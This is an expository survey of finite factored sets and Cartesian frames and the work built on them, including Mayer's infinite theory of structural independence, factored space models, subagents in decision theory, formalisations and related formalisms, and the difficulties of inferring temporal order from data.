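The earlier four-number example, with size and parity as factors, illustrates the equation. If a number is even with probability 0.7, raising the probability of "small" from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of "outer" from 0.50 to 0.54. Both "small" and "outer" depend on size, so they cannot be independent in every distribution. If even and odd were equally likely, the probability of "outer" would happen to stay at 0.5, so an example with fair coins can misleadingly suggest that such events are always independent.

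The argument so far allows a factor to affect A for one choice of P and Q and B for another. To rule this out, the proof moves gradually from one pair of distributions to the other. Along the way, the relevant differences are polynomials in a single variable, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. Each factor can therefore be relevant to A or to B but not to both. The last and most technical step shows that the factors relevant to an event are exactly its history. Conditioning on a third event makes the formulas longer but doesn't change the plan of the proof.

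A similar argument gives a stronger theorem. If two variables are independent throughout some open region of the factorizing distributions, however small, then they are independent in all of them. So arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can destroy any independence that does not come from the structure. Temporal inference relies on the step from observed independence to orthogonality, and the theorem supports that step as long as nobody chose the probabilities on purpose. Someone who divides people at the median height does choose them on purpose, so the theorem does not help with Garrabrant's problem of height and age.

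### Conditioning on continuous quantities

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer 2024) sets out the infinite theory in full. A version of the paper was Mayer's master's thesis at the University of Bonn. The main difficulty, which also weakened Appel's half-theorem, is that each exact value of a continuous variable usually has probability zero, so we cannot simply work out a history for one value at a time.

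In the finite theory, a set of factors can be a history given an event only if combining its values from one point in the event with the other factors' values from any other point in the event always gives a point in the event. With two factors, this means the event is a rectangle. Mayer's counterexample shows that this test fails for continuous variables.

Let each of the two factors consist of two separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1, so that the whole space consists of four unit squares. A variable Z groups the points of these squares into fours, with one point from each square:

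- (a, b) in the first square;
- (a + b/4, b) in the second;
- (a, b + a/4) in the third;
- (a + b/4, b + a/4) in the fourth.

(Points that do not fit into such a group each get their own value of Z.) The four points are the corners of a rectangle, so by the finite test, learning Z should leave the two factors independent. Suppose that all points are equally likely, and that we learn Z only approximately, so that (a, b) could be anywhere in a tiny square. In each of the first three unit squares, the corresponding points fill a region of the same area as the tiny square. In the fourth, they fill a region only 15/16 as large, because both coordinates shift at once. This ratio stays the same however precisely we learn Z, so the four corners have probabilities 16/63, 16/63, 16/63 and 15/63. If the factors were independent, multiplying the probabilities of opposite corners would give the same product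 for both pairs, but the products are in the ratio 16 × 15 to 16 × 16. Learning Z therefore makes the factors slightly dependent, even though each of its values leaves a rectangle.

The example also shows that no single history is correct for every distribution. When all points are equally likely, the history of the first factor given Z must contain both factors. But if a distribution puts probability 1/4 on each corner of a single rectangle and zero everywhere else, learning Z leaves the factors independent, and the history of the first factor given Z contains only that factor.

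Mayer solves this by fixing a reference distribution and considering only factorizing distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. The history of X given Z is then the smallest set of factors that, together with Z, determines X and is independent of the remaining factors given Z. This history may vary with the value of Z, and the conditions need not hold on a set of outcomes with probability zero. If the independence holds for the reference distribution, it holds for all the others. To prove that a smallest set exists, Mayer shows that the overlap of two qualifying sets also qualifies, as does the overlap of a shrinking chain of them. The existence of a smallest set then follows from Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for finding smallest or largest elements in infinite collections.

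With these definitions, both halves of the fundamental theorem hold. X and Y have disjoint histories given Z, apart from outcomes of total probability zero, if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution Mayer considers. The proof again uses relevance. It also needs a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani about infinite products, which lets Mayer break any change of distribution into countably many changes, each to a single factor. Mayer also shows that the definition of history is not entirely arbitrary. Among all definitions that satisfy the theorem and three other natural requirements, it always gives the largest history. One of the three is that a more informative variable never has a smaller history than a less informative one.

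The question about finitely many 1s now correctly has an empty history. By the zero-one law, one of its two answers has probability zero, so we can ignore that answer and need no factors to determine the other. Similarly, in Garrabrant's counterexample, at least one of the strings "all 0s" and "all 1s" has probability zero, so the question about that string has an empty history and is orthogonal to the other one. Garrabrant did not want to call the two questions orthogonal, and under his reading of orthogonality he was right that the theorem fails. Mayer saves the theorem by giving up some of the purely combinatorial meaning that histories have in the finite theory, where they don't depend on probabilities. This seems a reasonable trade-off for statistics, though perhaps less so for someone who wanted histories to describe what depends on what.

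For finitely many factors with countably many values, we can choose a reference distribution that gives every element a positive probability, so there are no exceptions to ignore. Mayer's theorem therefore proves this case of Garrabrant's conjecture, in agreement with the result that Appel credits to Filan. For continuous values, the theorem holds only relative to a reference distribution. Mayer conjectures that we could drop the reference distribution if the history assigned sets of factors to events instead of to single outcomes.

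The theory has not been extended to continuous time, which was the main reason for Garrabrant's interest in the infinite case. Mayer thinks it highly likely that the theory extends to processes that move in separate steps, such as a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one. The proof would still work because we can change the probabilities of one step without changing those of the others. In continuous time we cannot do this, because changing how the process gets from one moment to another generally destroys the Markov property. Mayer does not know how the theory could cover this case, and the paper contains nothing on physics.

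The paper does contain one result on temporal order. It concerns structural causal models, which are more detailed than causal graphs because they specify each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own random noise. The noise terms are independent, so they can serve as factors. Suppose we know a household's rent and what it has left after paying it, but not its income. We find that the rent is independent of the sum of the two, and we assume that this is not a numerical coincidence. The history of the rent is then contained in that of the remainder, as in Garrabrant's two-bit example, and Mayer proves that the rent must be a direct or indirect cause of the remainder.

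Addition replaces matching here, and Mayer extends the argument to any operation that can be undone, as subtraction undoes addition. The argument requires that each variable in the model need its own noise, which is true here because the unknown income is the noise for the remainder. Mayer describes the example as a toy setting.

### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* returns to finite sets. A factored space model of some observations consists of a finite factored space and a function that assigns an observation to each element of the space. Some factorizing distribution over the space must also produce the observed probabilities. The factors can remain hidden. Every set of observations has a trivial model with a single factor, so the interesting models are those whose structure explains the independences in the data.

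Garrabrant and colleagues describe their models as a reframing of the ones in Garrabrant's 2021 paper, and their main theorem is his fundamental theorem in Mayer's notation. Besides the new proof and the stronger version of the theorem, they add a careful comparison with causal graphs. They show that one can convert any causal graph into a factored space that keeps its d-separations and its order of ancestors, so the classic theorem about d-separation follows from theirs. The reverse conversion is not always possible.

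Their main example is an average. Suppose that a room has several thermometers, that a computer averages their readings, and that the heating runs at a power that depends on this average plus some random error. Three things are true of this room:

- If we know the average, the individual readings tell us nothing more about the heating.
- If we know the individual readings, the average tells us nothing more about the heating, because we can calculate it.
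- If we know neither, learning the readings and the average does tell us something about the heating.

No causal graph has d-separations that match all three facts. In any graph, if the heating is separated from the readings given the average, and from the average given the readings, then it is separated from both together. The natural graph, with arrows from the readings to the average and from the average to the heating, does not match the second fact, because two variables joined by an arrow are never d-separated.

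A factored space with one factor for each reading and one for the random error gets all three right. Given the readings, the average has only one possible value, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with the heating's history. Given the average, the readings' history contains only reading factors, and the heating's history contains only the error factor. With nothing given, these two histories overlap.

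The example matters because an average is about the simplest coarse description that depends on a detailed one. The temperature of a gas is likewise a function of the energies of its particles. A factored space can hold both levels at once, while other researchers make a separate causal model for each level and define maps between the models.

To prove formally that factored spaces can represent more than causal graphs, Garrabrant and colleagues use a smaller example, with one variable that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and a second that records whether the first is above 0. The first variable determines the second, so given the first, the second is independent even of itself. A causal graph cannot represent this, because d-separation never separates a node from itself unless that node is given. On its own, this example is a rather weak argument for factored spaces, since a small change in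 the rules for graphs could accommodate it, and the thermometer example is a stronger one.

As early as 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced D-separation, with a capital D, for causal graphs in which some nodes are functions of their parents. Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation does not cover the thermometer example. According to Mayer, it takes into account that a variable is a function of its parents, but not which function. Suppose that U₁ and U₂ are independent, and that X₁ = U₁ + U₂ and X₂ = U₁ − U₂. Then X₁ + X₂ = 2U₁, which is independent of U₂. A criterion that uses only the arrows misses this independence, while the history of the sum contains only U₁.

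Structural independence cannot capture some patterns of statistical independence, including one that arises in encryption. Suppose a sender compares each bit of a message with a random bit from a secret key and transmits a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The message is statistically independent of the key and of the transmitted text, so an eavesdropper who sees only the text learns nothing about the message. But the key and the text together reveal it. As with the fair coins, structural independence cannot behave like this, so no factored space model can match these statistics exactly. The natural model correctly treats the message and the text as structurally dependent, since the sender computed the text from the message. But someone who had only the statistics and assumed that every independence was structural would get this wrong.

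### How many factorizations a set has

Garrabrant's sequence for the number of factorizations is entry A338681 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. His paper gives the numbers for sets of up to 25 elements. They vary widely between neighboring sizes. For example, a set of 23 elements has one factorization, while a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹.

The counting is elementary. To count the ways to factor a set of 12 elements into one factor with three parts and one with four, we arrange the elements in a grid with three rows and four columns. There are 12! arrangements, but reordering the rows or the columns does not change the factorization, so we divide by 3! · 4! and get 3,326,400. The same method gives 332,640 factorizations with factors of two and six parts. For factors of two, two and three parts, we also divide by 2, because swapping the two factors of equal size does not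 change the factorization, which gives 9,979,200. With the trivial factorization, the total is 13,638,241, the number in Garrabrant's table.

The sequence has little bearing on agents or time. Its large numbers are misleading even for temporal inference, because most of these factorizations differ only in the names of the elements. If factorizations that differ only in this way are counted as one, a set of 24 elements has just seven, one for each way of writing 24 as a product of whole numbers greater than 1.

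### Decidability and other open problems

Neither *Factored Space Models* nor *A Theory of Structural Independence* addresses whether temporal inference is decidable, or Garrabrant's related question of how large a factored set one has to check. Their main theorems do not help much with either question, because they determine which independences follow from a known factored space, while temporal inference requires considering every factored space that could have produced a given set of independences.

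The LessWrong posts tagged *Finite Factored Sets* do not seem to contain an answer either. In July 2026, none of their titles referred to decidability or to a limit on size, and none of the posts were from 2026. This is only moderate evidence that the problem is still open, because someone may have published a result elsewhere or under another name.

Finding axioms for orthogonality, another problem on Garrabrant's list, might also settle decidability. Given a complete set of rules from which a computer could derive every valid conclusion about temporal order, one program could search for a derivation of a proposed conclusion while another searched for a factored set that refuted it. One of them would eventually succeed. Mayer proves, as do Garrabrant and colleagues, that structural independence obeys five general laws, including symmetry and the law that excludes the encryption example.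 Neither paper shows that these laws are complete.

Neither paper addresses Garrabrant's idea of inferring time from data without any independences, either. For cause and effect among logical statements, Garrabrant's main obstacle was the uniform distribution on four elements, which has three questions that are independent in pairs but not all together. Mayer proves that if every two variables in a collection are structurally independent, then all of them are independent together, even when there are infinitely many factors. This is mildly bad news, because it means that moving to infinite sets does not remove the obstacle. No title in the LessWrong index mentions the symmetric factored sets that Garrabrant had in mind as a repair.

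## What was built on Cartesian frames

People have explained Cartesian frames to philosophers, checked them by computer and translated them into other formalisms, but have proved less about them than Mayer and others have proved about factored sets. Much of the later work cites frames but does not depend on them.

### Acts and subagents in decision theory

Garrabrant wrote the longest follow-up in September 2021 with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild of the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine. Decision theorists usually start from a given list of acts and ask which is best. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild instead study how that list changes when one describes the situation in less detail, and how the lists of several agents combine. They call the paper a fragment of the 2020 sequence, and they leave out observation and time. They mostly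 add an argument for why philosophers should care about the work.

Their example of a change in detail is an agent who is offered a snack and can ask for chocolate or not.

| | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose we care only about how much the agent enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. With these numbers in the cells, the first two columns are identical, and so are the last two. Merging each pair leaves two environments, one with chocolate and one without. The kind of fruit drops out because it makes no difference to the decision. Frames that turn into the same matrix once we merge identical rows and columns are called biextensionally equivalent, and the theory generally treats them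 as interchangeable.

The paper connects this to a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about simplified models, which he called small worlds. The problem is what guarantees that the best act in a small world would still be best in a more detailed one. Frames give a precise way to move between the two levels, but the paper has no probabilities, so it cannot express the claim that an act maximises expected utility. It leaves that for later work.

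In another of the paper's examples, a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, so it is always better than the highway. But the seaside road has a higher expected value than the country road only if the probability of sun exceeds one half plus twice the probability of rain, and a frame contains neither probability. The paper therefore states Savage's problem more clearly but doesn't solve it.

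The authors find subagents the most intriguing feature of frames, and they distinguish two kinds. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, she faces the same weather with fewer options, which makes her an "additive" subagent of the driver she was before. A team member is a "multiplicative" subagent of the team, because the team's action depends on what all its members do, and each member can treat the others as part of the environment.

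The paper's one numbered theorem is that every subagent relation combines these two, commitment and team membership. Suppose a firm's sales department sets a high or a low price, and its finance department borrows or doesn't, but never borrows when the price is low. The sales department is then a subagent of the firm in two steps. The firm commits itself to three of the four combinations, and the two departments divide the choice among those three. The general proof takes the same two steps. Restricting the larger agent to the options its parts can jointly produce is a commitment, and the parts then form a team that makes up the restricted agent. The proof takes only a few lines, and the result is more a check that the definitions fit together than a discovery about firms.

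The authors hope to apply subagents to the independence thesis, the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Some earlier work counted a group as rational if all its members were successful. With frames, one can construct the group as an agent with its own options and ask the same questions about it as about its members, such as whether it maximises expected utility. This also differs from social choice theory, where the individuals and the group rank the same list of alternatives. The authors raise further questions, such as how much damage a few members with the wrong values can do to a group, but don't answer them. They expect the framework to "pay philosophical rent". Frames are essential to the paper's mathematics, but their philosophical uses are only proposals there.

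### A machine-checked version

A Google DeepMind repository contains a formalisation of Cartesian frames in HOL, a theorem prover based on higher-order logic. HOL accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof, written in a formal language, follows by the rules of logic. The developer set out to formalise the results of Garrabrant's sequence but ran into a problem of size. Restricting the work to finite frames would avoid this problem.

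The problem comes from Cantor's theorem, which says that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose there were a set K of all frames over some set of worlds. Garrabrant's definition allows any set to serve as the agent's options, including a set of frames, so each subset of K would be the agent's options in some frame. Different subsets give different frames, so K would have at least as many members as subsets, which is impossible.

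Mathematicians usually get around this by saying that the frames form a "class", a collection too large to be a set. That is hard to do neatly in HOL, and the developer's definitions required the frames to form a set. Allowing only countable frames would not help, because the theory also needs, for any two frames, a third frame whose agent options are the morphisms between them. A morphism is a pair of functions, one translating the first agent's options into the second's and the other translating environment options in the opposite direction, so that both ways of working out the resulting world agree. Two countable frames can have uncountably many morphisms between them, but two finite frames have only finitely many.

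Garrabrant replied that restricting the theory to finite frames loses little, since he had mostly imagined frames as finite. He mentioned game theory as one case where infinite frames would be natural, because a player may choose at random, for example by carrying an umbrella with probability 0.3, and there are infinitely many such probabilities. Anyone who wants to add probability to frames, as his co-authors do, may therefore need more than the finite theory.

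Formalising Cartesian frames exposes mistakes in proofs. One reader of the sequence found a small mistake by eye, an S that should have been a T in the proof that an agent who observes two properties also observes whether at least one of them holds. But formalisation can't show whether Garrabrant's definition of "observes" is a good one.

### Other formalisms

In February 2021, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how to turn a Cartesian frame into what he called a generalised model. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of possible combinations of their values, and a probability distribution over these combinations, which may be incomplete. Armstrong wanted a single format for models of every kind so that he could study what happens to our concepts and values when one model of the world replaces another. *“Generalised” models* gives the example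 of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. *Generalised models as a category* describes the maps between generalised models.

In his example, an agent chooses whether to think about green or red and whether to go for a walk or stay at home, while the environment is either safe or has bears. This gives four options, two environments and eight possible worlds. The features of the generalised model are the agent's option, the environment's option and the world, and together they have 64 combinations. Each of the agent's options leads to exactly one world in each environment, so 56 of the combinations get probability zero. The other eight can each get probability 1/8.

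We recover the frame by ignoring the exact probabilities and looking only at which combinations are possible. Armstrong proved that every frame, and every morphism between frames, comes from a generalised model in this way. His models therefore contain everything a frame does, plus probabilities. These are not quite the probabilities a decision theorist would want, because they also cover the agent's own options, which the agent of a frame is free to choose among.

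The translation had little influence on the rest of Armstrong's project, where he treated frames as one more kind of model that his format could represent. *Generalised models* collects five of his posts on the subject but leaves out the one about frames. In May 2022 a category theorist argued in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* that Armstrong had not pinned down which maps between models should count. His maps specify only whether a situation in one model is compatible with a situation in the other, while the models use probabilities. Several combined models can therefore fit the same map, and none of Armstrong's versions seemed to capture the important case of updating on evidence. Armstrong also lists the poor fit between improved probabilities and the category theory as a weakness. The criticism does not affect the result about frames, because that result uses only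 maps that come from morphisms of frames.

Adele Lopez's introduction to Chu spaces, also from 2021, relies even less on frames. Lopez describes a Chu space as a set of pieces and the permitted ways to colour them, with a row for each piece and a column for each colouring. Two unrelated pieces x and y have four colourings in black and white. To express that x comes before y, Lopez requires y to be black whenever x is, which leaves three colourings.

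A map between Chu spaces takes pieces forward and colourings backward, just as a morphism of frames takes agent options forward and environment options backward. Sending x to x and y to y gives a map from the unordered pair to the ordered one, because the unordered pair permits all three of the ordered pair's colourings. It does not give a map the other way, because the ordered pair does not permit a black x with a white y. Lopez represents groups in a similar way with eight colours, although even the two-element group then has 41 columns, and the Klein four-group, which has four elements, has 1,045. None of this involves agents, but Lopez planned a sequel that would discuss Cartesian frames.

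Other researchers had been using Chu spaces for decades. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) mentions proposed applications to concurrent computing, hardware verification, game theory and fuzzy systems. In 2007, thirteen years before Garrabrant's sequence, the economist Stefano Vannucci made a first attempt to represent all the standard forms of games as Chu spaces. Vannucci's *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024) extends that attempt. Its introduction discusses earlier work on Chu spaces but does not mention Cartesian frames. Vannucci also sets up the matrix differently from Garrabrant. For a game in which players choose strategies, each row is a set of strategies, one for every player, each column is an outcome, and each entry shows only whether those strategies lead to that outcome.

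One of Vannucci's definitions is almost the same as Garrabrant's. A coalition of players can force a set of outcomes if its members have strategies that guarantee an outcome in the set whatever the other players do. If the coalition is the agent and everyone else is the environment, this is Garrabrant's definition of ensuring a property. Vannucci also uses a weaker condition, that for every choice by the others, the coalition has some reply that leads to an outcome in the set. An agent that cannot see the weather meets only the weaker condition for "my umbrella matches the weather", because it has a matching choice for each kind of weather but no single choice that matches every kind. An agent that can see the weather before choosing meets both conditions. Garrabrant's idea of control therefore overlaps with existing game theory, and his definition of observation seems more distinctive.

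### Boundaries and counterfactuals

In his 2022 posts on boundaries, Andrew Critch also asks where an agent ends and its environment begins. He defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside, the "viscera", from everything else, meaning that causal influence between them passes through the boundary. The boundary's passive features direct influence inward, and its active features direct it outward. The boundary and viscera together must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. In a cell, the boundary would be the membrane, with receptors among its passive features and pumps among its active ones.

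This definition does not use frames, and it has no list of options and no free choice. Its passive and active features are much like the input and output channels of the older model, so it restores something Garrabrant had deliberately removed. Unlike those channels, Critch's boundary is a physical part of the world that the system has to maintain, so it can be damaged or leak. A frame cannot represent a leak because it assumes a clean split between the agent's options and the environment's. Boundaries are better seen as an alternative to frames than as an application of them. Garrabrant has also written a comparison of the two.

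Garrabrant returned to agency in *Counterfactability*, which LessWrong lists under *Finite Factored Sets* and dates to November 2022. He calls an event counterfactable if, once we know it has happened, learning the factors in its history would give us no more information about anything we care about. If we care about everything, this means the event completely fixes some factors and leaves the others open. In the earlier example with four numbers, "small" is counterfactable because it fixes the size and leaves parity open, but "inner" is not because it fixes neither.

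Now take the agent that can see the weather before deciding about its umbrella. One factor is the weather, and the other is the agent's policy, which has four possible values, one for each row of the larger umbrella matrix. The event "the agent has an umbrella" fixes neither factor, so it is unclear what would have been different if the agent had had one. Garrabrant replaces the event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and involves no new factors. He shows that two well-known theories of choice amount to different ways of doing this.

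- Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, replaces the event with the policy of carrying an umbrella whatever the weather. The weather stays as it was.
- Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning of it, picks a full combination of weather and policy at random, according to how likely each is given that the agent has an umbrella.

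Suppose that rain and sun are equally likely, and that the agent carries its umbrella only in rain with probability 0.7 and follows each of the other three policies with probability 0.1. On the causal reading, the chance of rain is still 50 per cent if the agent has an umbrella. On the evidential reading it is 80 per cent, because the agent is four times as likely to carry an umbrella in rain as in sun.

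If the agent's options are already counterfactable, as the four policies are, the two theories always recommend the same choice. This result covers only versions of the theories in which the agent chooses a whole policy in advance. The theories' disagreement then looks like one about how to fill in missing detail, and Garrabrant thinks both fill it in badly. In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who think alike, the agents share some of their reasoning but not all of it, and the right choice depends on how much they share. He offers no general rule for working that out, and he warns that he will probably regret some of his definitions.

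One reader objected that the history of any real event includes nearly everything that happened on Earth beforehand, so a counterfactable event would have to describe almost the whole world. Garrabrant answered that we can take whatever happened before the decision as given and use a coarser model with smaller histories. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on choosing a good model.

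He also suggested an analogy with machine learning. We would like a system's output to include everything in its history that bears on what we care about, such as whether the system is trying to deceive us. The same reader pointed out that a complete record of the computation would meet this requirement, but we still couldn't tell which part of it reveals deception. Garrabrant agreed.

The essay uses factored sets throughout and doesn't use Cartesian frames. It does keep one idea from frames, which is to treat the agent's options as whole policies rather than single actions.

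### Why frames led to fewer theorems

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Any matrix of worlds is a Cartesian frame, so very little can be true of all frames. Most of the numbered results in the paper for philosophers show that two definitions agree or that an operation behaves as its name suggests. Stronger results would require additional structure, such as probabilities or preferences, which Garrabrant and his co-authors left for future work. A factorization is much more restrictive. Most families of partitions do not form one, and this restriction makes the fundamental theorem possible.

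That theorem also gave other people a definite problem to work on, which was extending it to infinite sets. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave vaguer questions, such as what structure the algebra of subagents has and whether the connection with linear logic, a branch of logic with closely related operations, might be fruitful. Someone could work on these for a long time without knowing whether they had succeeded. Mathematicians had also already worked out much of the general theory, since frames are Chu spaces.

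Frames probably also had a smaller potential audience, because they start from an agent that can choose freely. AXRP presented factored sets as a way to model dependencies, such as those between the moves of two chess players, without assuming any notion of belief or agency. Someone who works on probability or causal inference can use factored sets without being interested in agents, as Mayer's theorems on independence show.

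Finally, Cartesian frames were their author's main project only briefly. Factored sets appeared seven months after frames, and anyone who took up frames after that was extending a framework its author had already moved on from.

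## Can the frameworks be applied to data or to trained models?

Both frameworks are elegant but, so far, largely disconnected from machine learning. Cartesian frames have no method for drawing conclusions from data, because someone has to specify the agent's options before there is a frame to study. Factored sets do come with a method for inferring order from statistics, so it could be tested on data. It works on small invented examples, but nobody seems to have run it on a dataset or a trained network. This is partly due to a lack of effort, but the examples also show where the method would struggle.

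### Inferring order from two bits

Let X be a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, and let Z be an independent bit that is 1 with probability 0.2. Let Y be X XOR Z, which is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match. Suppose an observer sees X and Y many times but never sees Z and doesn't know how Y came about. The observer will find roughly these frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
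| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

X and Y are dependent, since both are 1 with probability 0.24, whereas independence would give 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114. With only these two variables, Pearl's basic method cannot determine whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both.

In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant says the obvious next question is whether X is independent of X XOR Y. In this example X XOR Y is the hidden bit Z, but the observer can compute it without knowing that. It equals 1 in the cells with probabilities 0.14 and 0.06, so it equals 1 with probability 0.20. X and X XOR Y are both 1 with probability 0.06, which equals 0.3 × 0.2, so they are independent. Y and X XOR Y are both 1 with probability 0.14, but 0.38 × 0.2 is 0.076, so they are not independent. If we read the independence of X and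 X XOR Y as orthogonality, the earlier argument about two bits applies, and X comes strictly before Y.

A hundred observations would usually be enough to show that Y and X XOR Y are statistically dependent. When X XOR Y is 0, Y equals X and is 1 in 30 per cent of cases. When X XOR Y is 1, Y is the opposite of X and is 1 in 70 per cent of cases.

The test resembles older methods. One commenter on the talk compared it to a technique in the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*, which fits Y as a multiple of X plus an error. If the error is independent of X, then Y is probably downstream of X. The factored sets test uses XOR where this technique uses subtraction. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite an earlier causal discovery method that uses independence between functions of variables, though only for two binary variables. Factored sets add a general theory in which X XOR Y is a variable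 like any other, so the test is one of many consequences of the theory.

### General position

The commenter cousin_it raised the main objection, which is also behind the earlier example of height and age. Suppose X and Y are each 1 with probability 0.5, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. Then X XOR Y is 1 with probability 0.2. X and X XOR Y are both 1 with probability 0.1, which is 0.5 × 0.2, so they are independent. Y is independent of X XOR Y for the same reason, so the test puts each of X and Y before the other.

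No factored set fits all of these independences at once. Running every test would at least reveal a problem, but someone who ran only the first would report an order with no basis in the data.

Garrabrant replied that the method is for probabilities in "general position", meaning that the structure forces every independence in the data, and none come from numbers that happen to match. If one picked the probabilities of the factors at random, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero. Causal discovery with graphs makes a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

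cousin_it then asked which real cases meet the condition, and offered an awkward one. Let X be whether a person has a car on Monday and Y whether the same person has a car on Tuesday. Monday comes first, but people without a car may be more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs. Whether the person's status changes (X XOR Y) then depends on X, and the test detects no order. It succeeds only if both kinds of change are equally likely, which looks like just the sort of coincidence that general position rules out.

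Garrabrant's answer was that general position is always relative to a structure. The car example makes this concrete:

- With two factors, Monday's status and whether it flips overnight, X is independent of X XOR Y whatever the probabilities are.
- With three factors, Monday's status, what happens overnight to an owner and what happens overnight to a non-owner, the independence holds only if two separate probabilities coincide.

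The same data can be in general position for the first structure but not for the second. Garrabrant and colleagues' method of converting causal graphs into factored spaces turns "X influences Y" into the second structure. So for an ordinary cause with a yes-or-no effect, the two-bit test works only when the noise flips the effect equally often in both directions. Errors in copying a bit might meet this condition, but it mostly fails when the effect is getting a disease or making a purchase.

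Probabilities that are close to one half but not equal to it also cause problems. If one of two fair coins is changed to come up 0 with probability 51 per cent, the other coin is no longer independent of their XOR. (Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, write that the changed coin becomes dependent on the XOR, but it stays independent as long as the other coin is fair.) The effect is so small that one would need about 10,000 tosses to notice it.

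This matters because mixing pushes probabilities towards one half. Garrabrant pointed out that the XOR of two independent biased coins is always closer to fair than either coin. If ten independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.3, the probability that an odd number of them are 1 is 0.49995. If X in the two-bit example were a bit recording whether that number is odd, detecting that Y depends on X XOR Y would take several hundred million observations.

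cousin_it made a similar point about physics. A system left to itself for long enough turns into a "soup" in which hardly anything looks correlated, so a method that reads apparent independence as orthogonality would find orthogonality everywhere. Garrabrant answered that these false positives would be only approximate. That is right in theory, but nobody with a finite sample can tell an exact independence from a very good approximation.

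### Not taking the variables as given

cousin_it asked for an example as persuasive as Pearl's, in which smoking leads to tar in the lungs and tar leads to cancer. Garrabrant replied by questioning that example. The same facts could be described with different variables, replacing tar and cancer with "how much bad stuff is in your body" and "the ratio of tar to cancer". The new pair might lead to a different graph, and the data don't show which pair is right. Garrabrant wants to keep what is good in Pearl's approach without depending on that choice, so he allows every partition of the outcomes as a variable.

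This seems to me the best reason to want the theory, but it is also what makes the theory so hard to compute with.

There are 4,140 ways to partition the eight possible outcomes of three bits, and more than ten billion ways to partition the sixteen outcomes of four bits. With four bits, a program could not practically test every pair of partitions for independence, let alone every pair given a third. Garrabrant called efficient inference even on small examples "very intractable" by default, though he hoped that mathematical insight would help.

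### What "before" means

Even a correct inference leaves the question of what one has learned. cousin_it described ten envelopes with numbers inside and told three stories about them:

- Alice looks into three envelopes, and Bob looks into all ten.
- Alice looks into three and tells Bob what she saw, and Bob then opens the other seven.
- Bob opens all ten and tells Alice what is in three of them.

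Alice influences Bob in the second story, Bob influences Alice in the third, and neither influences the other in the first. But if the envelopes are the factors, the history of Alice's knowledge always contains three of them and the history of Bob's contains all ten. Her knowledge is therefore strictly before his in every story, so "before" seems to mean only "depends on fewer basic facts".

Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he speaks of time rather than causality. He thinks the information in Alice's knowledge does come before the information in Bob's, and that the information her knowledge contains describes it completely. A causal graph can include a variable and an exact copy of it, with an arrow to Y from only one of them. Garrabrant thinks two variables with the same information must have the same place in time, and he regards this as perhaps the largest disagreement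 between his theory and Pearl's.

In another story, Alice also opens a special envelope that she never mentions to Bob. Her knowledge then does not come before his in Garrabrant's order. If she later forgets what was in the envelope, her knowledge does come before his, as if forgetting had taken her back in time. Garrabrant accepted that his order can disagree with physical time in such cases. What Alice knows after forgetting is a coarser variable, which may have a different place in the order.

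When Garrabrant was asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before", he said he had no great answer, "which isn't a great sign", but he did offer some conclusions. If X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y (useless for learning about it) is also orthogonal to X. And if X and Y both appear in a causal graph that fits the data without coincidences or deterministic links, the graph has a path from X to Y. The second conclusion is causal, but it assumes that X and Y are suitable variables for such a graph, which is the assumption Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

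A deterministic world with two cells, also from Garrabrant's replies, shows that the inferred order can differ from the order in time. At each step, the first cell keeps its value and the second becomes the XOR of the two. If the cells start as X and Z from the two-bit example, they hold X and Y after one step, and X and Z again after two. The independence of X and Z identifies them as the basic facts, so Y comes after Z. But the second cell holds Y at step one and Z at step two, so its content at step two is "before" its content at step one.

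### Attempts to use factored sets

LessWrong's index lists 29 posts on *Finite Factored Sets*, and none of their titles mentions a program, an experiment or a dataset. Such work may exist elsewhere, but the listed posts closest to applications are exercises, questions and translations.

Thomas Kehrenberg worked through three standard causal graphs in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022): two causes with a common effect, a chain, and two effects with a common cause. In the first, A and B are bits, and C is A XOR B unless a six-sided die shows a 6, in which case C is 0. The factors are A, B and the die, so the set has 24 elements. A and B are orthogonal, and both come before C.

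If we learn that C is 1, A and B stop being orthogonal, just as size and parity did when we learned that the number was outer. Kehrenberg recovered the expected independences in all three graphs and found that the rule for conditional histories is more like a fundamental law than d-separation is. But he knew each structure in advance, checked it by hand, and inferred nothing from data. He also warned readers that he was not using the more exciting parts of the theory.

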